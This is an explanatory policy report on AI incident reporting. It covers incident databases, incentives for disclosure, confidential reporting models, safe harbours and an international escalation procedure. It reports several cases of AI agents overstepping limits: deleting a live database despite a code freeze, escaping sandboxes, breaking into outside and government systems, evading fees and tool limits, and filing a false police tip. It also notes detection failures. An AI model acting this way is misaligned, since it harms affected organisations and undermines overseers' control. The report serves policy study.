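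AIM has six times as many entries as AIID, but it can count the same incident more than once. Its software treats related articles published more than four days apart as possibly separate events, so news of a lawsuit over an old incident can create a new entry. AIID's editors link reports to incidents by hand. The version of AIID that Russo and colleagues used linked 3,805 reports to 815 incidents, or nearly five reports per incident.

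Allmendinger and colleagues merged AIID, AIAAIC and AIM into one list. They dropped AIM reports that involved no harm, and counted an event and any later lawsuits or investigations as one incident. Even after this cleaning, 6,129 of the 9,001 remaining incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026 came from AIM alone.

All these collections miss incidents that never become public. An incident enters a press-based database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI, records it and tells a reporter, and the database then picks up the story. A chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager is much more likely to be included than a credit model that quietly overcharges people in certain districts of a non-English-speaking country, even if the credit model harms far more people.

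### The Agent Incident Registry

The newest collection, *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), covers only incidents involving AI agents. The team searched 17 types of source and found 602 candidate incidents made public between 2022 and September 2026. They linked candidates that shared identifiers, sources, dates or similar titles, and a curator checked each proposed link. Merging 115 duplicates left 487 records. Each record has a source that the team could open and a word-for-word supporting quotation. The team set aside another 52 leads that did not meet this standard.

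The registry separates harm that actually happened to someone from a demonstration that it could happen. It also records how each case became public.

| How the case became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in the real world | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A weakness reported responsibly, usually to the vendor | 199 | 2 |
| A researcher's demonstration | 86 | 3 |

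Of the 487 records, 184 (38 percent) involve actual harm. This share depends on what gets published, so it is not the chance that an agent failure hurts someone. If researchers published another 200 harmless demonstrations, it would fall to about 27 percent without any agent becoming safer. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24 percent involve harm, or 40 percent if the ten largest sources are left out.

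The same problem affects the comparison between fully autonomous agents and assistants. Harm occurred in 54 percent of the records on fully autonomous agents and 8 percent of those on assistants. But more than half of the fully autonomous cases were real attacks or failures, compared with fewer than one in ten of the assistant cases. Readers therefore can't tell from the registry how much of the difference in harm is due to autonomy and how much to the way the cases came to light.

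The registry is more useful for finding gaps in tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a test set of 1,054 cases, and found that every InjecAgent case begins with an attacker's hidden instruction. A developer who relied on InjecAgent would learn nothing about the 92 failures in the registry that had no attacker.

One curator decided the original labels, and a second reviewer could see them while checking, so the registry has no measure of how often people labeling independently would agree. The team works for a company that sells security products for agents. The most important limit is that the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked.

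### One deleted database in two schemes

In July 2025, a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The table compares a plausible way to record this incident on the OECD's form with an entry under the registry's rules.

| | OECD form | Agent Incident Registry | What happens in translation |
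|---|---|---|---|
| AI's role | "Direct cause" | The agent acted | Matches |
| Harm | Economic or property harm | Actual harm, with data loss | Mostly matches |
| Autonomy | The most the system is capable of | Semi-autonomous, judged by what it did in this case | Looks alike but may not match |
| Severity | "Incident" or "serious incident" | Only whether harm occurred | Registry loses the degree |
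| Trigger | No separate question | No attacker | OECD form loses it, except in free text |
| Safeguards | No separate question | Type of safeguard and whether it failed | OECD form loses them, except in free text |
| Industry affected | Optional | No standard field | Registry loses it |

The autonomy row is the most misleading because both schemes have four levels but define them differently. The OECD asks about the system's maximum autonomy, while the registry codes what the agent did, regardless of its advertised maximum. The same agent could correctly be at the highest level in one scheme and the second highest in the other, so a programmer who matches the levels in order can introduce errors.

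The number of incidents is just as uncertain. The registry counts the deletion once, however many articles describe it. AIM could count it twice if a second wave of articles appeared a week after the first. Anyone who combined several collections could count it once for each collection. The dataset in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* has 9,705 entries from three collections and keeps the duplicates between them.

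Suppose the same fault had deleted the databases of a hundred customers. A regulator counting victims would record 100 incidents. The registry might record one, because it gives each campaign or vulnerability a single entry. AIID might list one incident and treat the others as "variants", its term for later events with a similar cause, harm and system. Each count is reasonable, but a graph that mixed them would be meaningless. A shared record should give the number of separate events, the number of people or organisations affected, and an ID that stays the same in every database.

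### What the counts reveal about trends

A rising number of press reports of AI incidents can mean that AI is becoming more dangerous, that more people are using it or that journalists are more interested. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that attention raises AIID's count, while fading interest in routine failures among editors and readers lowers it. It says that under-reporting is probably now the much larger effect.

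Mengesha and colleagues show how misleading raw incident counts can be. They looked for US cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. Matching AIM entries rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one individual case remained in 2024 and three in 2025. The AIID count was too low, because a few of its 12 matching entries for 2025 summarised whole groups of conversations. Together, the 12 entries represented between about 10,000 and 110,000 instances of harm.

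They then made a separate estimate from OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US conversations in which users sought support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations the chatbot handled badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share handled badly | 60% | 33% |

Total harm grew, but the average conversation became safer. The estimate assumes that other companies' chatbots behaved like ChatGPT, and the researchers put the probability that use was growing while the rate of harm was not at only 59 percent. Even so, the estimate comes much closer to answering the question than the jump from 8 to 77 does.

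Press-based records can still prove that a type of failure happens, describe it in detail and set a minimum for how often it occurs. They can also show a trend if the biases in press coverage stay roughly constant, but that is unlikely in a year when AI agents suddenly become major news.

Confidential reports could supply much of what the press can't, including near misses, safeguards that worked, exact versions and the agent's own logs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) covers voluntary channels and near-miss reports in its lessons from nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. Companies have contributed little so far. They reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents in the sample that Allmendinger and colleagues studied. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), AIID founder McGregor blames companies' low reporting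 largely on the fear that lawyers will use such records in court.

Confidential reporting alone wouldn't show whether incidents are becoming more common. Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that the voluntary reports in its confidential aviation system can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen. To calculate a rate, an authority also needs to know how much people use each model. Developers could report that separately, for example as the number of agent sessions each month, without describing any incident.

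## Getting companies and staff to report candidly

Companies rarely volunteer their own AI failures, which is understandable because most of the harm from reporting falls on them. Regulators may investigate, as the EU's AI Office did after OpenAI notified it about Hugging Face. Customers may leave, and anyone harmed can quote the report in court. Most of the benefit goes to others, since the company already knows what happened. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) points out that other developers can use such information to improve their safety practices, plan for emergencies and screen customers.

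Suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company $5 million in legal work and lost business, earn it $1 million in goodwill, and save other developers $20 million. The overall gain would be $16 million, but the company would lose $4 million. If it stays quiet, there is a 10 percent chance that the incident comes out anyway and the company pays the same $5 million plus a fine. Silence is cheaper on average unless the fine is above $35 million, and New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. If legal protection cut the cost of prompt reporting to $2 million, the fine would only have to exceed $5 million. If the chance of discovery also rose to 20 percent, even a token fine would be enough. These figures are invented, but fines of the size now in the law probably can't solve the problem alone.

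A detailed report can also help attackers. If a company explains which flaw its agent used to enter another firm's servers, criminals can try the same flaw on firms that haven't fixed it. Security researchers usually keep a flaw secret until a patch is ready. Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim note in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that this works less well for AI, because a model misbehaves only some of the time and its developer can't easily remove the behaviour. A company that waits for a complete fix before publishing could wait indefinitely.

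### Who sees a report

| Channel | What it mostly receives | Who else sees it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | Serious incidents that the law covers | Other authorities; the public gets an anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | It is linked to penalties, so companies have reason to write as little as possible |
| Confidential body without enforcement powers, such as NASA in aviation | Mistakes and near misses | Everyone, after the body removes names | Nobody has to take part, and AI has no widely adopted equivalent |
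| Industry group, such as the Frontier Model Forum | Technical details of flaws and threats | Member companies | Outsiders can't check what members share |
| Affected organisations | What happened to their own systems | Whoever they choose to tell | They depend on the developer for the agent's logs |
| The public | An edited account | Everyone, including attackers | Least detail |

One incident can require several of these channels, and a developer can share different details through each. Cybersecurity teams mark documents with the Traffic Light Protocol, in which red limits a document to the people in the exchange and clear allows anyone to pass it on. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), for example, is marked clear. A developer could send an exact description of the flaw to the affected company under red and publish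 a general description of the agent's behaviour under clear.

Information about incidents also has to reach the developer. Wei and Heim cite a European poll in which 81 percent of consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider, 26 percent told the manufacturer and 10 percent told a government agency. If a hospital's AI booking agent runs on another company's model, patients will complain to the hospital, and the model's developer may never hear of it.

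### Lessons from nine industries

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each along seven dimensions. The table applies the same dimensions to NASA's aviation reporting system and California's SB 53.

| Dimension | Options | NASA's system | SB 53 |
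|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Learning or accountability | Learning | Mainly accountability |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | Aviation staff to NASA | Developers, and members of the public, to a state office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Safety | Safety, and security if someone steals or alters a model's weights |
| How far the danger has gone | Hazard, exposure to it, near miss, harm | Everything short of an accident | Mostly harm |
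| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary | Mandatory for developers |
| Reporter's identity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential | Known to the state |
| What follows | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Warnings and published reports | Possible penalties for not reporting |

Few reporting systems are designed for both learning and accountability, because people won't confide in an agency that can fine them for what they tell it. Industries that want both usually run several systems. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, alongside its mandatory reports.

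Mandatory reporting usually covers severe harm, and there is some evidence that it changes behaviour. One study in the review found that complaints of identity theft fell by about 10 percent when American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted encrypted data, so companies there didn't report breaches even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about breaches fell by 13 percent. But a legal duty doesn't guarantee reports, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points to low compliance with the duty to report bad reactions to vaccines. It recommends making reporting mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

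Voluntary channels are most useful for near misses, which are far more common than disasters. In one hospital study, 82 percent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1 percent caused major harm. Wei and Heim found a consensus that nobody should face punishment for reporting their own near miss. Sidhu and colleagues still consider it an open question how to support voluntary AI reports beyond what the law requires.

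The findings on anonymity are more mixed. Fear of reprisal is a main reason people don't report, and it persists even in systems that don't collect their names. Anonymous reports are also harder to investigate because nobody can contact the reporter afterward. Legal protection may matter more, at least in medicine, where 72 percent of physicians in one survey said they would be more likely to report if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Wei and Heim didn't weigh the costs and benefits of having reporting systems at all, and their examples are all American.

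### How NASA's aviation system works

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines.

The FAA set up a reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, took over in 1976. A pilot, controller or mechanic sends a report with contact details to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read it and may call with questions. They then remove identifying details, send the reporter a slip as proof of filing, and alert the FAA to urgent hazards. NASA publishes many reports in a searchable database. The system has received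 more than two million reports, according to Wei and Heim.

The immunity is narrower than people often assume. The FAA can't use a report as evidence against the person who filed it, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, it can still investigate and put a finding on the person's record. It waives the penalty only if the violation was inadvertent and didn't reveal a lack of competence, the person filed the report within ten days, and the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years. The immunity also doesn't stop passengers from suing the airline.

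Copying the design doesn't guarantee success. NASA runs a similar system for American railways, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing. These developers compete fiercely, have almost no unions to help run a programme, and might gain too much influence over a regulator that worked closely with them.

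Anonymizing reports would also be harder in AI. Many airlines fly the same aircraft, so NASA can delete an airline's name and still publish a useful report. Only a few companies train frontier models, and other developers need to know the model's version to judge whether the failure concerns them, but the version identifies the company. A confidential reporting system for AI could protect the engineer who filed a report, but the company would need legal protection instead of anonymity.

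### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

The closest thing frontier AI has to a shared channel is a voluntary agreement that the Forum's members signed in March 2025. The companies now sharing information are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities:** flaws in a model's safety or security, such as a jailbreak that works or a way to poison its training data.
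- **Threats:** attempts to steal or manipulate models, including who is behind them and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in weapons development, cyberattack or acting autonomously.

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, for instance to improve their tests or prepare for incidents. In a February 2026 update, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members had exchanged information about security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity requests that could serve either legitimate or harmful work.

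In its May 2026 brief, the Forum credits the exchange with "concrete safety and security improvements". Neither document gives the number of items shared or an example of a failure that one member avoided because another had warned it. The material is shared only among members. In May the Forum was still exploring how to share with governments, and it said in its presentation at NIST's workshop that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. Mistral and Zhipu.ai are not members, although the Forum plans to bring in other frontier developers.

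It is also unclear how much the agreement covers accidents inside a company. OpenAI's agents breaking out of a sandbox would probably count as a capability of concern. But one of the most useful lessons from that case was that on-call staff saw an alert and let the test continue, and this doesn't fit any of the three categories well.

Antitrust law is another reason for caution because it restricts agreements between competitors. Telling a rival that a monitoring tool missed forged credentials is unlikely to be a problem, but agreeing with that rival to delay both companies' next models until the tool is fixed could look like an agreement to restrict output. The Forum's brief describes legal and technical arrangements meant to ensure compliance, but this is the Forum's own account. Members can reduce the risk by sharing technical facts, keeping prices and release plans out of the discussion,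 and deciding separately what to do.

In 2015 Congress gave companies an antitrust exemption for exchanging information about cyber threats, in a law written to expire after ten years. A similar exemption for AI would need to cover failures that involve no attacker, which the 2015 law didn't address.

### Plans for a federal channel

The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Several American industries already have such centres, through which companies exchange warnings about cyberattacks. Under the plan, the AI centre would share information on security threats among operators of critical infrastructure. That would help a power company whose AI system came under attack, but it doesn't obviously cover incidents in which a developer's own agent misbehaved.

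NIST has taken a wider view. At its workshop in May 2026, NIST's *ai incident response sketching problem space* proposed one line of work on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. More than 400 people attended, and NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. The report covers harm from unintended actions as well as attacks, and identifies gaps in how organisations prepare for and respond to incidents. NIST's list of future work includes monitoring, collecting evidence, sharing incident information, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. Those responsibilities were therefore still unsettled more than fifteen months after the Action Plan.

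The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a broader voluntary hub, probably at NIST, for reporting failures, accidents and security breaches. It asks whether a company that found a dangerous flaw before release would tell the world, confidentially notify the government or quietly patch it, a choice that is now largely up to the company.

### The disclosures of autumn 2026

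Companies report other people's misconduct more readily than their own failures. For example, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists two Anthropic reports from 2025 that show the company catching people who had tried to misuse Claude.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes Claude models exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, getting around token or fee requirements for data, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

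The false police tip shows that a company can teach others a lot about an incident without helping attackers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, buy anything, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The model found a page about an unsolved homicide and submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone who matched the description, although the page didn't contain one. Police systems flagged the tip as spam and nobody investigated it. Any developer can check its own instructions for the same omission in a few minutes. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches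 such behaviour.

The police called the delay "unacceptable", but a developer can be late at three stages: noticing the event, then telling the people affected, and then telling the public.

| Incident | Event to detection by the developer | Detection to telling those affected | Detection to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, July | About a week | Same day | One day |
| False police tip, July | About ten weeks | A week or two | About two weeks |
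| Early Claude Opus 4.6 entering an outside system, January | About seven months | About five weeks at most | About five weeks at most |

Detection took longest in all three cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains how the company missed the January case. It first searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three break-ins. In August, while gathering records to share with METR, staff discovered that the search had overlooked some transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, but found nothing else as serious. An outside review can therefore help before the reviewer reads anything, because the company has to assemble its records properly.

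When OpenAI's agent entered Australia's Medicare portal, the main failure was late notification, since OpenAI knew about the breach and waited a month. A legal deadline and an up-to-date list of government contacts would help prevent such delays. Neither would have helped in the January case, because Anthropic didn't know about it. Delaying publication is sometimes sensible, for instance while the affected organisation repairs a flaw, but that doesn't justify a delay in telling the organisation itself.

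Outside testers can also disclose incidents. The UK's AISI published its own report of unsanctioned behaviour by Claude Mythos 5 during a cyber test, so the public didn't have to rely on the developer.

Anthropic drew unwelcome attention by being open. Moon (2026) covered its report under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the visa applications prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A company that had never searched its transcripts would have had nothing to disclose and would have avoided the headlines.

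### Safe harbours and their limits

A safe harbour is a rule that shields those who report promptly and candidly from some legal consequences. In November the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. This should make companies more willing to report to the federal government. But federal agencies can't stop a state attorney general, a European regulator or an injured customer from taking action, so a developer with users worldwide would still have reason to be careful about what it writes.

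Critics worry that a safe harbour rewards negligence. OpenAI's staff had a warning on 27 June and let the test continue. If a prompt report after the break-in had cancelled all liability, OpenAI would have had less reason to act on the warning. Victims of serious harm could also lose out, because they might need the developer's report to prove a claim. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep product defects from the public.

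Much of this objection depends on what the safe harbour covers. Since 2005, American law has generally kept hospitals' reports to patient safety organisations out of court, but patients can still use their own medical records. An AI law could likewise protect the report while leaving the agent's original logs available to victims. It would have to require companies to keep those logs, because some firms write less down when they fear lawsuits. It could also copy the FAA's conditions and exclude deliberate violations, late reports and repeat offenders.

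A narrow safe harbour will produce fewer reports than a broad one, because companies partly fear lawsuits by victims. That trade-off seems acceptable for incidents that hurt someone. Near misses have no victims to compensate, so broad protection for them does little harm and would probably bring in far more information.

### Protecting staff who speak up

The FAA can promise not to suspend a pilot's licence, but an AI engineer doesn't need a licence and mainly fears being fired or sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists reported it.

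California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. In Europe, the AI Office opened an anonymous channel in November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower protections have applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

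California's whistleblower protection has the same gap as the state's reporting trigger. An engineer who wanted to report the 27 June alert would have struggled to show a catastrophic risk. Other Californian law protects employees who report suspected violations, but ignoring an alert may not break any law. The July version of the federal FRONTIER Act wouldn't help, because it has no whistleblower channel.

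A confidential reporting body like NASA's could fill part of this gap, because an engineer could describe a near miss without accusing the employer of anything. It would still need a rule that confidentiality agreements don't apply to such reports. It would also need a rule against trying to identify who sent them, because an employer could probably guess if only six people ran the test.

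## When an incident needs an international response

A country can handle most AI incidents on its own. If a chatbot at a Danish tax office gives wrong advice, Danish officials can switch it off, read its records and write to the people affected. A report might help other countries avoid the same mistake, but they don't need to act urgently.

An incident that crosses borders is harder to contain. Suppose a US company's AI agent breaks into a server in Australia and uses it to reach another in Japan. Australia can disconnect its own server, but only the company can stop the agent, and Japan may not look for damage until someone warns it. Escalation means passing an incident to a higher or international body because it needs a coordinated response.

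The evidence is also scattered, because the company has the agent's logs while each victim sees only what happened on its own network. Teo (2026) warned in *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo* that countries may come to rely on AI systems they don't control and can't fully inspect, which leaves policymakers with little idea of how a system works when it fails. A government can ask another to help get records, but formal legal requests often take months.

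Other countries need to hear about some incidents before any harm occurs. Once thieves have copied a model's weights, nobody can recall them, so a warning helps only if it gives those countries time to prepare.

### The eight-criterion procedure

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose a procedure for deciding which incidents need an international response. They collected 27 candidate factors from AI laws, incident databases and older safety fields, and reduced them to eight criteria, which assessors apply in order:

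1. Did AI help cause the event, and how confident are the assessors? If AI played no part, they discard the incident.
2. Do existing laws exclude this kind of event, for example because it is military? If so, they discard it. The procedure adds no exclusions of its own.
3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a model? If so, they escalate immediately, even if nobody has been hurt.
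4. Does the event share a root cause with other recent incidents? If so, they assess the whole group together.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and how severe is it on a scale from 1 to 5?
6. Do countries need to work together to contain it?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others? Assessors consider in turn whether people can contain the event, regain control, restore the technical systems and repair the effects on society.
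8. If people narrowly averted harm, did the near miss reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate. It applies to anything that meets criterion 3 and to harm of level 4 or 5 that spreads across borders. "Alert" means countries should share information or offer help. "Discard" means no international response is needed, although a national authority may still have a lot to do.

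Gomez and colleagues left out whether anyone intended the harm, because assessors rarely know this in the first hours. The World Health Organization (WHO) likewise expects countries to report an outbreak whether it is natural or deliberate.

Read literally, criterion 3 would have covered the Hugging Face breach as soon as OpenAI realised its agents had escaped, although the breach probably met no American reporting trigger. But if there were hundreds or thousands of similar escapes, as some company researchers think, escalating all of them would overwhelm any international body. Criterion 3 needs a narrower definition of losing control, perhaps limited to cases where agents enter an outsider's system or the developer can't promptly stop them.

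### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues applied the procedure to ten documented incidents, then changed facts such as the number of countries affected to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, including children | Escalate | Combined severity |
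| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, exposed a database with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbot users showed signs of mental health crises, with some reported deaths | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert | Wider relevance without severe harm |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
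| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Military exclusion |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI could have revealed the danger but didn't cause it |
| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A pro-Kremlin network of more than 280 websites planted false stories that chatbots repeated | Escalate | Pattern, spread and irreversibility |

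The ricin case is the most worrying of the three cases that the procedure discarded. If investigators later found that a model had helped the plotters, the outcome would change from "discard" to immediate escalation. A fourth outcome, such as "pending", would keep a case open until officials know what AI contributed.

Two of the escalations are doubtful. Escalation requires harm of level 4 or 5, but the Grok images and the mental health cases scored only 3 in several categories, even after assessors had grouped the individual events. The severity scale has no good description of distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity, and no way to combine moderate scores across categories. Elsewhere in the paper, Gomez and colleagues rate the Grok images, taken together, at 4 to 5. If assessors had followed the scale strictly, both cases would apparently have been alerts.

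Incidents that fall short of the severity threshold may still qualify for escalation. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) describes spread and irreversibility as further checks on these incidents. The procedure would need to state whether passing those checks leads to an escalation or only an alert. The procedure also ignores who the victims are, so a deepfake of a child gets the same severity score as one of an adult.

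The immediate trigger is ambiguous too. The Chinese-linked hacking campaign set it off, although people misusing a model to spy on others doesn't clearly fit any of the three conditions in criterion 3. The incident in which a coding agent attacked a maintainer led only to an alert, even though the agent had acted autonomously.

These results can't show how often the procedure would be right. Gomez and colleagues tested their own procedure on incidents they chose, and judged the outcomes themselves. No independent assessor had decided beforehand which of the ten deserved an international response. The two Russian entries also share a record in the AI Incident Database, so they aren't fully separate cases. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge the incidents differently, and recommend exercises with a wider group. The test is much more useful for finding ambiguous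 rules than for showing that the procedure works.

### Four faults in existing triggers

The test also led Gomez and colleagues to four weaknesses in current laws, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53.

A developer may notice that someone has stolen its weights but be unable to see what the thieves do with them. Under SB 53, the theft becomes reportable only when it leads to death or injury, by which time it may be too late to act. Gomez and colleagues would escalate an incident before any harm occurs if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible damage is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and its consequences.

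At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, a rate that would reach a million in just over six days. An assessor who looked at each image separately might never see anything severe enough to report. The proposed remedy is to group incidents that occur within a set period and share a technical fault, a model capability or a context.

Grouping incidents requires data that no single developer has. Even pooling every developer's records would not have exposed the Russian campaigns, because intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors found them from outside the AI systems.

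Some thresholds rely on legal terms that are hard to measure. One of the EU's categories is "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". To apply it, a developer would have to list all the relevant obligations, decide what infringes each one, and work out how an infringement would appear in its data. Few could do this during an emergency. California's limits of 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in damage are easy to measure but leave a large gap. A cyber breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users would fall below both.

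Triggers designed for single events work poorly for continuing harms. OpenAI has disclosed that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Gomez and colleagues call this a standing condition because the harm has no clear start or end. It also exists in many countries at once, so a trigger based on cross-border harm would either be permanently active, and therefore uninformative, or never activate.

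### Watching for abnormal change

For standing conditions, Gomez and colleagues recommend an approach banks use for fraud. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed a level set in advance. AI developers would similarly report an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm, such as a sudden spike, a sustained rise or the crossing of a fixed level.

Developers would first have to agree on what to count. OpenAI's figure covers users in possible crisis. Anthropic instead examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a conversation distorts someone's beliefs, values or decisions. It found severe potential in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The two measures overlap, but nobody can add them together or use one to check the other. Both also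 come from one-off studies, while an alarm would require continuous measurement.

Suppose a chatbot has 700 million weekly users and the share showing signs of crisis rises in a month from 0.07 to 0.10 percent, or from 490,000 people to 700,000. That increase is far too large to be chance, but it could have a harmless cause, such as a more sensitive detection tool. The increase should therefore prompt an investigation before anyone concludes that the chatbot has become more dangerous.

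The approach has a serious weakness, because whatever harm exists when monitoring begins becomes the baseline. A steady 500,000 people in crisis would never set off an alarm that responds only to change. The rate of harm can also fall while the total rises, as in the estimates by Mengesha and colleagues for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm. Authorities would need to track both and set an upper limit on the total that doesn't depend on the baseline.

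### Precedents in health, nuclear power and finance

Gomez and colleagues took the idea of immediate escalation partly from the WHO and the idea of grouping incidents from the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which covers technology failures at financial firms. Nuclear power has its own notification treaty.

| | WHO health regulations | Nuclear notification convention | DORA |
|---|---|---|---|
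| What triggers a report | Any case of four listed diseases, or another event that meets at least two of four tests | An accident that may release radioactive material across a border and affect another country's safety | A failure that affects critical services and exceeds set limits |
| Who reports to whom | A country to the WHO | A country to those affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | A firm to its regulator, which informs EU bodies |
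| Deadline | 24 hours after the country assesses the event | Immediately | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after it becomes aware of it |
| Penalty for silence | None | None | National regulators can impose one |

The four always-notify diseases are smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, new types of human influenza and SARS. A single case is enough to require notification, since even one case of smallpox would be extraordinary. An AI list would work the same way only for events just as rare, which is another reason to define loss of control narrowly.

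A list alone can miss new dangers. Until the WHO's members revised them in 2005, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When SARS appeared in southern China in November 2002, China had no duty under them to report it, and the WHO received an official report only in February 2003. The revised regulations add four questions for unlisted events: is the event serious, is it unusual, could it spread internationally, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade? A country must report the event if the answer to at least two is yes. The eight-criterion procedure also combines a short list with more general questions, which is probably its best feature.

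Countries adopted the nuclear convention in September 1986 in response to Chernobyl. The reactor had exploded early on 26 April, but the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish power plant had detected the fallout. The convention requires a government to share the time, place and nature of an accident, but lets that government judge whether the release matters to its neighbours. It does not generally require governments to report near misses, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is optional.

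DORA is the most useful model for measurable triggers. Its limits include more than 100,000 clients or 10 percent of a service's users, an outage of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and losses above €100,000. Firms must also count failures together if they have the same apparent root cause and occur at least twice within six months. Suppose a bank with 2 million clients has two outages of a critical service after the same faulty update. Each affects 60,000 different clients and costs €70,000, so neither exceeds a limit. Together they affect 120,000 clients and cost €140,000, which exceeds two limits and makes them one major incident.

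An AI version of the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) could use numbers that developers already have, such as how many accounts and countries were affected and how many hours an agent was out of control. But DORA is EU law, which regulators can enforce. Countries without a common lawmaker would have to write similar rules into their own laws.

### Why governments report or stay silent

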